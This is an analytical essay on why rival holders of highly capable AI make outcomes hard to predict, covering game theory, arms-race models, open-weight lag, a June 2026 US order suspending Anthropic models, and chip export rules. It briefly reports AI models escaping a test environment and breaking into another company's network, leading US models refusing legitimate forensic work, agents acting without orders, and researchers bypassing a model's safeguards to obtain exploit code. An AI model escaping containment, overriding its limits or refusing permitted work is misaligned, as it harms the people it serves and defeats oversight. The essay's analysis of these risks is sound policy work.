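# Highly capable AI in the hands of several rival parties, and why the result is hard to predict

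## What the argument claims

Several governments and companies build or run very capable AI systems, and many of them are rivals. One worry is that when several parties that are not allied can each direct highly capable AI, what they and their systems do together becomes harder to predict, and the risk of catastrophe rises. This worry is about the combination more than any single system. Writers on AI safety and on international relations have both made versions of this argument. "Highly capable AI" here means AI that can give whoever directs it a large military, cyber, scientific or economic advantage. A "holder" is any state, company or group that can direct such a system for its own ends.

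Suppose two states, A and B, and a company, C, each hold highly capable AI. One night somebody breaks into the network that runs A's electricity grid and blacks out two provinces for six hours. As far as A's investigators know, only B's and C's systems have the skill for such an attack, but A has never been able to test either. The traces would also look the same if an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction) had acted without orders. If A strikes back at B and C was responsible, A has started a second conflict and left the attacker alone. If A waits, it may invite another blackout. B is innocent but cannot prove it, and when it sees A's forces go on alert, it must decide whether to put its own on alert too. C's managers may not know what their own agents did that night. Even a well-informed outsider could not predict whether the crisis would be settled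 by a phone call or lead to war.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Access to highly capable AI spreads to parties that are not allied.
2. Each party's best action depends on what the others do.
3. The parties cannot reliably observe one another, and cannot bind one another to a promise.
4. Their joint behaviour is therefore hard to foresee, for them and for anyone watching.
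5. Some of the outcomes that remain possible are catastrophic.

The conclusion is that the risk of catastrophe rises. Premise 1 is a factual claim about who can obtain highly capable AI. Premise 2 is almost a truism for rivals with no authority above them. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, described the mechanism for states: measures that make one state safer usually make others less safe, so even a defensive build-up looks like a threat and draws a response, which then seems to confirm the original fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state is an aggressor.

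The argument relies most on premise 3. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that present tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. But they also note that advanced AI might help states monitor arms-control agreements and even make binding commitments. If such tools arrived and rivals trusted them, premise 3 would weaken, and premise 4 with it. The argument therefore depends on conditions between the parties that can change.

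### Holders, allies and poles

Parties are "non-allied" when no shared command, treaty or trusted commitment lets each one know what the others are doing. This does not depend on nationality, so two companies in the same country are non-allied if neither knows what the other is training.

The word "holder" covers companies and non-state groups because governments are not the only ones that have the technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics of the comparison stress that non-state actors do much of AI research and development, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. A smaller group can become a holder without developing anything, by stealing a model or downloading an open-weight one (a model whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and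 alter it). A customer who only rents access is a borderline case, since the provider can watch the use and cut it off.

International-relations scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two, or three or more leading powers. The Cold War is the usual example of bipolarity, because the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else. The number of these powers, or poles, can differ from the number of parties that hold capable AI. If two states own nearly all the computing power and two hundred other groups run a capable open-weight model, the world is bipolar but has more than two hundred holders. Which number matters depends on the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) grants that the world is multipolar but models only two states, because so few countries have the computers and the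 talent to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). That seems fair for a race to the frontier, but it would be a poor simplification for studying who might use AI to make a pathogen, because a party that isn't a great power could matter a good deal there.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who say that a world where many parties have highly capable AI is unpredictable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

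The simplest reason is that the parties do not know each other's aims and abilities. State A does not know what C's system can do, or whether B wants a confrontation. Waltz (2000) wrote that uncertainty about the comparative capabilities of states multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. With AI, the parties may not even agree on what they are competing for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a split between those who see a winner-take-all contest for superintelligence and those who see an ordinary technological race, and predicts a volatile environment as a result. Inspections, spying, or disclosure would, at least in principle, reduce this kind of ignorance.

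More information might not make the result easier to predict when several outcomes are stable. Such a stable outcome, called an equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, so even complete knowledge of the friends' tastes would not tell you which shop they will choose. In the invented crisis, "everyone stands down" and "everyone stays on alert" may both be stable in the same way.

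Some strategic problems, including the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, have only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two holders, A and B, choose once, at the same time, and cannot enforce a deal. Each can cooperate (say, by holding back an unsafe system) or defect (by rushing it out). The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
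|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Take A's side. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting pays more either way, and the same goes for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had. (Playing the game repeatedly can change the answer, because a player can then punish a defection later.)

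The game changes if the 5 becomes a 2, perhaps because both parties come to think a rushed system might escape control and ruin the winner too. Cooperating is then the best reply to cooperation, since 3 is more than 2, but defecting is still the best reply to defection, since 1 is more than 0. The game now has two equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses, and the outcome changes in much the same way. If both states fear a rival's victory more than they fear losing control of the technology, a race is the only stable outcome. If they fear losing control more than in that case, a joint pause and a joint race can both be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If that fear is greater still, both states pause.

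Rivals cannot observe that penalty because it exists only in the minds of the people deciding, so ignorance and multiple equilibria make each other worse. Suppose A's temptation payoff is still 5 while B's has fallen to 2. If B assumes A's payoff is also 2, B holds back, expecting A to do the same, and gets 0 when A does not.

Chaos, in the mathematical sense, is behaviour that follows fixed rules but cannot be forecast far ahead, because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If two starting values differ by one part in a million, the gap between them roughly doubles per step on average, and after about twenty steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other. If a crisis among A, B and C worked like that, an hour's delay in one message could completely change the outcome, even if every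 party's aims and habits were known. This is the most demanding of the claims. Supporting it requires evidence about how the parties adjust to one another over time, and a list of what they want is not enough.

### From unpredictable to dangerous

Unpredictability does not by itself make the situation dangerous. The coffee-shop game is unpredictable, but its worst likely result is a mediocre coffee, and the chaotic sequence always stays between 0 and 1. Predictable situations can also end badly, as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does for both players. Waltz argued in 1988 that states behave predictably where a competitive system limits their freedom, and such a system can still produce repeated wars.

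Uncertainty alone doesn't raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one arrangement has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and another has a fixed but unknown rate, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent. The second is harder to predict but no more dangerous over one year, since its average rate is also 2 per cent. Over fifty years it is slightly safer, with about a 43 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, against 36 per cent for the first. This is because a low rate would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe over that period by more than a high rate would lower it. The argument therefore needs a further premise that connects uncertainty to risk.

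Waltz offers miscalculation as one way that uncertainty can cause war. He argued in 1988 that in a multipolar world it is uncertain who threatens whom and who will deal with a threat. An ambitious leader can therefore hope that his opponents will fail to unite, and may start a war that a clearer view would have deterred. Waltz's examples are the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg before the First World War and Hitler before the Second. He thought the typical error of a bipolar world, overreaction, was much the lesser evil, leading at worst to some wasted arms and perhaps limited wars. That seems too optimistic. As Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, a crisis between two powers. Much of the uncertainty in their own paper is also between two powers, the United States and China. The claim that a third or tenth holder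 of highly capable AI would make things worse is a separate one.

Another candidate is irreversibility. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed anything a state could gain by winning, because the harm would be global and permanent. If holders keep moving from one outcome to another and one of those outcomes is permanent, such as extinction, the total risk of reaching it keeps growing over time. This holds only if the chance of reaching it in any given period does not shrink towards zero as the parties learn to live with each other. The nuclear powers have avoided such an outcome for some eighty years, though people disagree about how much of that was due to learning.

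### Where the idea comes from

Scholars disagreed about how the number of rival powers affects stability long before the question was applied to AI. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) examined a view then widely accepted among students of diplomacy, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from bipolarity towards multipolarity. Waltz, who became the best-known opponent of that view, argued that when there are two great powers, each watches the other and responds at once. President Truman could not say of Korea in 1950 what Neville Chamberlain had said of Czechoslovakia in 1938, that it was a faraway country about whose people his own knew nothing. Waltz's argument relied heavily on a single long peace, the Cold War.

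The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term "multipolar" to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, he used it for any situation in which no single agent takes over the world. This is broader than the usage in international relations because it includes a world split between two AI powers. The present argument builds on his point that forecasting a multipolar future requires knowing how the agents interact, which is unnecessary when a single agent is in charge. His own forecasts in that part of the book were mostly economic (wages falling to the price of a machine, population growing until resources run out). One member of the reading group drew from Bostrom the idea that multipolar futures have very high variance and could turn out very good or very bad. This claim is about the spread of outcomes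 and leaves the average open.

Later writers on AI safety turned to the interaction itself. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes a 2020 essay by Jesse Clifton on the problem of equilibrium selection among separately deployed systems and a 2021 essay by Andrew Critch on what a multipolar failure would look like. Another forum post, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, says the dangers of many holders are hard to weigh against those of a single holder, but calls it puzzling that the single-holder future has so many supporters when its risks remain unaddressed. One of those risks is that the prospect of one party taking over could provoke rivals to strike first.

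Policy circles revived the Cold War model more or less directly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 recommendation to the United States Congress, from its commission on economic and security relations with China, for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which major powers hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could sabotage it. Both proposals fit a contest between a few large states that can find each other's projects. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what happens if those conditions no longer hold. If AI development spreads to more countries, an agreement has more parties to satisfy, and if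 fewer states align with the United States or China, those two can no longer settle the matter between themselves.

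## How access to the strongest AI systems spreads

A party that wants highly capable AI can train its own system, download one, steal one, copy one by collecting its answers, or pay to use one. These routes give it very different degrees of control over the system. A group that has downloaded a model can keep running it for years whatever anyone else decides, while a paying customer can lose access in an evening, as customers all over the world did in June 2026.

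### What each route gives the newcomer

A party that trains a system from scratch gains the most, because it ends up with the weights (the model's trained parameters), the code and data behind them, and staff who can build the next version. Training takes many chips and a lot of money, though perhaps less than the leaders' budgets suggest. Z.ai, a Chinese company that began releasing its GLM language models in 2021, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet in July 2026 CAISI judged the company's GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Revenue understates what Z.ai can spend, since its market value was $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July. Such a developer usually lacks the computing power to keep pace with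 the leaders, so it reaches the same capability some months later.

Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so people who download it can remove its safety controls or train it further for a particular task, as Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They get the product of someone else's training run for almost nothing, but unless they have the chips and staff to keep training the model, they have to wait for someone to publish a newer one. Hardware also limits how much they can do with it, since running a thousand copies at once takes far more chips than running one. A developer that regrets publishing a model can stop distributing it, but the copies already downloaded will keep working.

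A thief who takes the weights of a closed model gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open one, but the model is stronger and there is no wait for a public release. The thief still needs hardware to run it, and would have to steal again to get an update. It is hard to know how often this happens, because thieves keep quiet and the owner may never notice. Training methods can also be stolen, sometimes by an employee who simply remembers them. They are very useful to a well-funded laboratory that is short of ideas, but almost useless to a small group without the chips to apply them.

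Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The distiller sends a stronger model a great many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. This can transfer some of the stronger model's skill without the distiller having to work out how to produce it. But the distiller doesn't get the original weights, and its model learns only the abilities that the questions drew out. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from, its own chips and staff, and continued access to the stronger model, which the provider can monitor and cut off.

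The best-known recent accusation is weakly supported. Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, described a suspicion that GLM-5.2 was illegally distilled from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios, which reported the claim, treated it as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. If the claim is true, the copy fell well short of at least one of its originals, because CAISI's overall assessment placed it near GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models on narrower cybersecurity benchmarks run by Graphistry and another company, Semgrep. Distillation may transfer some skills better than others, or those benchmarks may be too easy to separate the best models from the nearly best.

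Customers who pay for access can use the strongest released model on the day it comes out, without buying chips or hiring specialists. But they can't inspect or alter the weights, and the provider can refuse their requests. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five U.S. senators, describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. When that company investigated, it had to use a Chinese model because leading US models refused too much of the forensic work. The provider's control is the main safety advantage of paid access, but it can also push legitimate users towards a model that nobody controls.

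### Cheaper computation helps the leaders too

Falling cost makes most of these routes easier, but it only partly equalizes the parties. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of getting more AI performance from each dollar spent on computation. The access effect is that more parties can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that every party, including those at the front, gets more performance for what it already spends.

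In one illustration, a large investor is the first to reach "Capability X". After computation becomes even more efficient, a second party with a moderate budget also reaches X. By then the large investor has reached a substantially higher level.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a party's effective computing power equals its spending multiplied by an efficiency factor that starts at 1 and doubles every year. Suppose also that X requires 100 units of effective computing power.

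- A leader spending 100 has X immediately.
- A rival spending 25 reaches X after two years.
- A small group spending 1 gets there in between six and seven years.

A party that spends 1/*k* of what the leader spends reaches the same level log₂ *k* doublings later. By the time the rival has 100 units, the leader has 400. The ratio is still four to one, as it was at the start, and it will stay there unless someone's spending changes.

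Whether that ratio matters depends on how the systems are used. A fixed piece of software has only so many flaws, so past some point a more skilled system finds nothing new and the latecomer has caught up for practical purposes. But if one side's system attacks a network that the other side's system defends, their relative skill matters, and reaching the same level two years late may not help much. Cheaper computation can therefore give many more parties access to strong systems while the same two or three powers stay well ahead of everyone else.

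### How many months behind

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is the most measured part of how access spreads. It is a rough guide to how long a new ability stays limited to a few parties. The usual method is to find how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 analysis found a lag of three months, so the gap had widened slightly on this measure.

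The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed for cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, and the open models were much cheaper to run and had safeguards that were easy to bypass. A simulated network may well be easier to break into than a real one whose staff are watching, which would inflate the absolute scores but needn't distort the comparison between models.

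Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five domains and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs US export controls, so it isn't a disinterested party, but nothing suggests that this affected the result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

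Part of the disagreement may come from which tests people use. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, likely in part because public questions end up in training data. That correction would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight, which is also CAISI's figure for DeepSeek, but the match could easily be a coincidence because CAISI's figure describes a single model. The post also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

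Open models seem to be four to eight months behind the models that companies have released, with the lower end more plausible for cyber work. They are further behind any stronger models that developers have held back. Anthropic, for one, gave its strongest model of June 2026 only to selected partners, and a developer may have a still better model in-house. These estimates also reflect what a model can do when testers run it, and a particular buyer, government or gang may lack the people and machines to get the same results.

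### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Organisations in more than 15 countries had already received an earlier version of Mythos, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

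Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

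Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn based on a copy of his letter, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

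Anthropic complied but objected. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, but said this order did not follow one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on the day the controls ended, reports that all eight models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the ability described in the Amazon report had spread long before the order.

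That doesn't fully answer the government, because Lutnick was worried about where the models might end up. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a state might reasonably want to keep it from hostile intelligence services even if the particular bypass was trivial.

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department relied on a 2018 export-control act and on a rule about military-intelligence users. But customers of Fable 5 send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, without ever receiving the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress to extend the controls to remote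 access also suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued.

Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back that day were all American. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide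 on 1 July with an added filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to the older Opus 4.8.

### Allies on the wrong side of the line

The order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, whether or not the foreigners were allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Anyone in Paris or Ottawa could still download a Chinese model, so for those eighteen days US allies had more dependable access to AI from America's chief rival than to the best American AI.

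Two days after the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in over-reliance and urged countries to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that President Macron of France said his country would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. It also cites the economist Clemens Fuest, who says Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. He wants more European data centres, chip factories and power supply.

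If those governments follow through, an order meant to limit who holds highly capable AI will have helped create new holders. This could happen, but the evidence so far is mainly speeches. The senators point out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the order. The rise reflects what investors expected customers to do, but it doesn't show whether many customers did it.

Allied access did not fully return to normal afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic left Britain's AI Security Institute out of the newer model's pre-release tests. An allied government that pays for access, or receives it as a favour, has much less control over that access than a government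 that owns the weights.

### Rented chips in third countries

The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close that gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a restricted country. The restricted countries include China, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI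 Chips Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation by TechCrunch, equates the threshold to the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

The department seems to have avoided the doubt about the June order by attaching the licence to the chips, which, unlike a model's answers, are clearly exported goods. The rule still applies after delivery. A data centre that already has the chips needs authorisation if it later starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on a restricted company's behalf, so a Chinese developer can't get around it by using a foreign middleman. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must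 assume that the rule applies.

A US rule on data-centre chips took effect on 19 November. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need their own licences, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that file reports. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need their own licences unless only pre-approved parties are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned that it would take countermeasures if Washington acted alone, as EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

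The threshold shows that the rule is meant to block companies from training their own leading models. Seven hundred and fifty chips are far too few to train such a model in competitive time, but more than enough to run a downloaded one. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could in principle run many separate copies of a model by renting below the limit in several unconnected places. A large training run is harder to split up this way because its chips need to work closely together. The rule should therefore make independent development slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but do little about smaller users of existing models.

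### Whether limits only buy time

Chatham House's experts argue that restrictions on valuable technology, whether models or chips, "will not fully prevent their proliferation". This seems right for a danger that arises once somebody reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to break into a certain kind of power station, because limits only delay it. It is misleading for a contest over who is ahead, where limits can do more. Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that export controls cut the rival's usable computing power from 25 units to a quarter of that. The rival now reaches Capability X after four years instead of two, and no single cut of this kind, however deep, stops it for good while efficiency keeps doubling. But its computing power falls from a quarter of the leader's to a sixteenth, and stays there for as long as the controls hold and the rival finds no other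 supply.

Limiting access to the strongest AI systems gives people time to prepare, which helps if they use it. In Project Glasswing, defenders used the time to look for holes in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, though probably not old industrial equipment that nobody has updated for years, and it would be very short for negotiating a treaty. Limits on access also reduce the number of parties that any later agreement has to satisfy, and the chance that one of them is reckless.

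The harm done by restricting access depends heavily on how a government does it. Chatham House objects that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow the development behind it, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The senators do not oppose limits, but they ask for standards fixed in law so that customers can tell in advance what might happen to their access. I think they have the better argument, because an ally's procurement officer would conclude after June that an unpredictable supplier is a reason to find another one. If Washington had announced a limit beforehand and allowed allied institutions access, it could have kept Mythos 5 from hostile intelligence services while losing much less trust.

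Neither the order nor the chip rule covers the publication of weights. The November rule removed an earlier control on exporting model weights, which was part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced. Keeping that control probably would have made little difference to open models, since the strongest of them in mid-2026 came from Chinese companies, and the US government does not control whether those companies publish the next one.

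## Why more independent parties are harder to predict

If access to highly capable AI keeps spreading, a forecaster has more relationships to follow, and their number grows faster than the number of parties. N parties form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair is either friendly or hostile, every extra pair doubles the number of possible combinations of friendly and hostile relationships.

| Parties | Pairs | Possible patterns |
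|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 |

Most of those patterns would never occur, because friendships and hostilities depend on one another. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, recalls the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. His example is Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but whose common hostility to Israel could draw them together. If every party followed that saying, and also sided with its friends' friends, the parties would always divide into two camps or all be friends. Five parties would then have 16 possible patterns instead of 1,024. Governments and companies follow the saying only loosely, so the realistic number is between the two.

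More pairs also give more chances for a conflict to start. If every pair had an independent 2 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war would be 2 per cent with two parties, about 6 per cent with three, 18 per cent with five and 43 per cent with eight. But the 2 per cent is unlikely to stay fixed as parties join. A government with seven rivals has less time and money for each of them, and it may hesitate to fight one while the other six watch. Predicting what the parties will do, rather than just counting what they could do, requires a model of how they react to each other.

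### A third party in an arms race

The best-known model of this kind comes from the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, cite two notes that he published in 1935. Let *x* and *y* be the stocks of weapons of two rivals. In Richardson's model they change at these rates:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

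The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each side's reaction to the other's weapons. The terms −*ax* and −*by* represent the restraint from cost and fatigue, which grows with a side's own stock of weapons. The constants *g* and *h* represent standing grievances, which would lead a side to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

In a simple arms race model, two identical rivals each add 2 weapons a year for every 10 the other has, scrap 3 for every 10 of their own, and add 10 more out of grievance. Both stocks settle at 100, where 30 new weapons a year replace 30 scrapped ones. If a third identical party joins with 100 weapons and is hostile to both, each party adds 20 weapons for each of its two rivals and 10 out of grievance, but still scraps only 30. All three stocks grow by 20 in the first year and by more in each later year. In general, N identical rivals settle only if the fraction of its own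 weapons each party scraps per year, *a*, is greater than its combined reaction to all the others, (N − 1)*k*, where *k* is the number of weapons it adds per year for each weapon a rival has.

This assumes that a party reacts as strongly to each of seven rivals as it would to a single one. If it instead divided a fixed amount of attention equally among them, each reaction would shrink to *k*/(N − 1), and the condition would be *a* > *k* however many parties there were. The effect of a new rival therefore depends on whether it adds to the threat a party feels or only takes a share of it.

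Anyone who knows the coefficients can easily forecast even the runaway race. Richardson's equations are linear (every reaction is proportional to its cause), and linear equations like these cannot produce chaos. The physicist Alvin Saperstein therefore used nonlinear ones. *The "Long Peace"* (Saperstein, 1991) describes a contest between two powers that gradually becomes a contest among three as the coupling between them changes. Saperstein used the change from smooth to turbulent behaviour in the equations to represent the change from cold war to hot war. The range of conditions that gave stable competition shrank as the system became more complex.

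A small invented example shows how that can happen. Each party's level of arms is measured from 0 to 1, and its level next year is *r* × *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is its rival's level now. Each party therefore arms more as its rival does, up to the middle of the scale, and less beyond it, perhaps because keeping up has become too expensive. For any *r* between 1 and 3, two parties settle at a steady level. With three parties, each reacts to its main rival as before and half as strongly to the other. If all three start at the same level, they follow the same formula with 1.5*r* in place of *r*, so they settle only if *r* is below 2. At *r* = 2.6, two parties would settle at about 0.62, but three parties have a multiplier of 3.9, and their levels keep changing so erratically that nobody could forecast them for long.

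In *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, Saperstein (1994) called his simple models "not empirically founded". He also had to assume that a world with a larger stable range is less prone to war. That assumption is doubtful, because a smaller range does no harm if the world stays well inside it, and wildly fluctuating arms budgets are not the same as fighting.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, Dresselhaus (2022) extended Richardson's linear equations to three parties and reached a more hopeful result. She claimed that any stable pair can be part of a stable trio, and that some trios are stable even though two of their members would be unstable as a pair.

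Her claim about stable pairs is right, since a newcomer that hardly affects anyone leaves the pair as it was. Her proof of the claim about unstable pairs fails. She counts a trio as stable when the matrix of its reactions has a positive determinant and a negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is the correct test for two parties but not for three. She also assumes that any two parties react to each other equally strongly. Under that assumption, a trio is stable only if all three eigenvalues of the matrix (the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of change) are negative. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is negative for every stable trio, and her test rules them all out. The same assumption also means that a stable trio cannot contain an unstable pair.

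Her conclusion can be true without the assumption. Suppose A and B each add 4 weapons a year for every 10 the other has, scrap 3 for every 10 of their own, and add another 10 out of grievance. On their own, their arsenals grow without limit. Now suppose a third party, D, protects them both, so each scraps 2 more weapons a year for every 10 that D has. D adds 2 a year for every 10 that A and B have between them and scraps 3 for every 10 of its own. A and B then settle at 60 weapons each, and D at 80.

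Western Europe may be a real case of a strong third party reassuring the others. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that without the United States as guarantor of last resort, the European Union would probably lose cohesion and its members would return to competing over security. The effect of a third party therefore depends on whether the other two find its strength threatening or reassuring. It is hard to think of a holder of highly capable AI that both the United States and China would accept as a protector, so the threatening case seems more relevant for now.

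### Players who learn from experience

In an arms-race model, each party decides only how much to arm. Parties with highly capable AI have many more options (probing a network, publishing a model, proposing talks) and can revise their choices as they see the results. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) asked whether players who learn this way ever stop changing their strategies when the game is complicated.

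In each randomly generated game, *p* players have the same number of possible actions, and a computer draws each player's payoff for every combination of actions from a normal distribution. The players then play the game repeatedly with these payoffs fixed.

Each player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the player updates the score like this:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff of the action against the others' current choices

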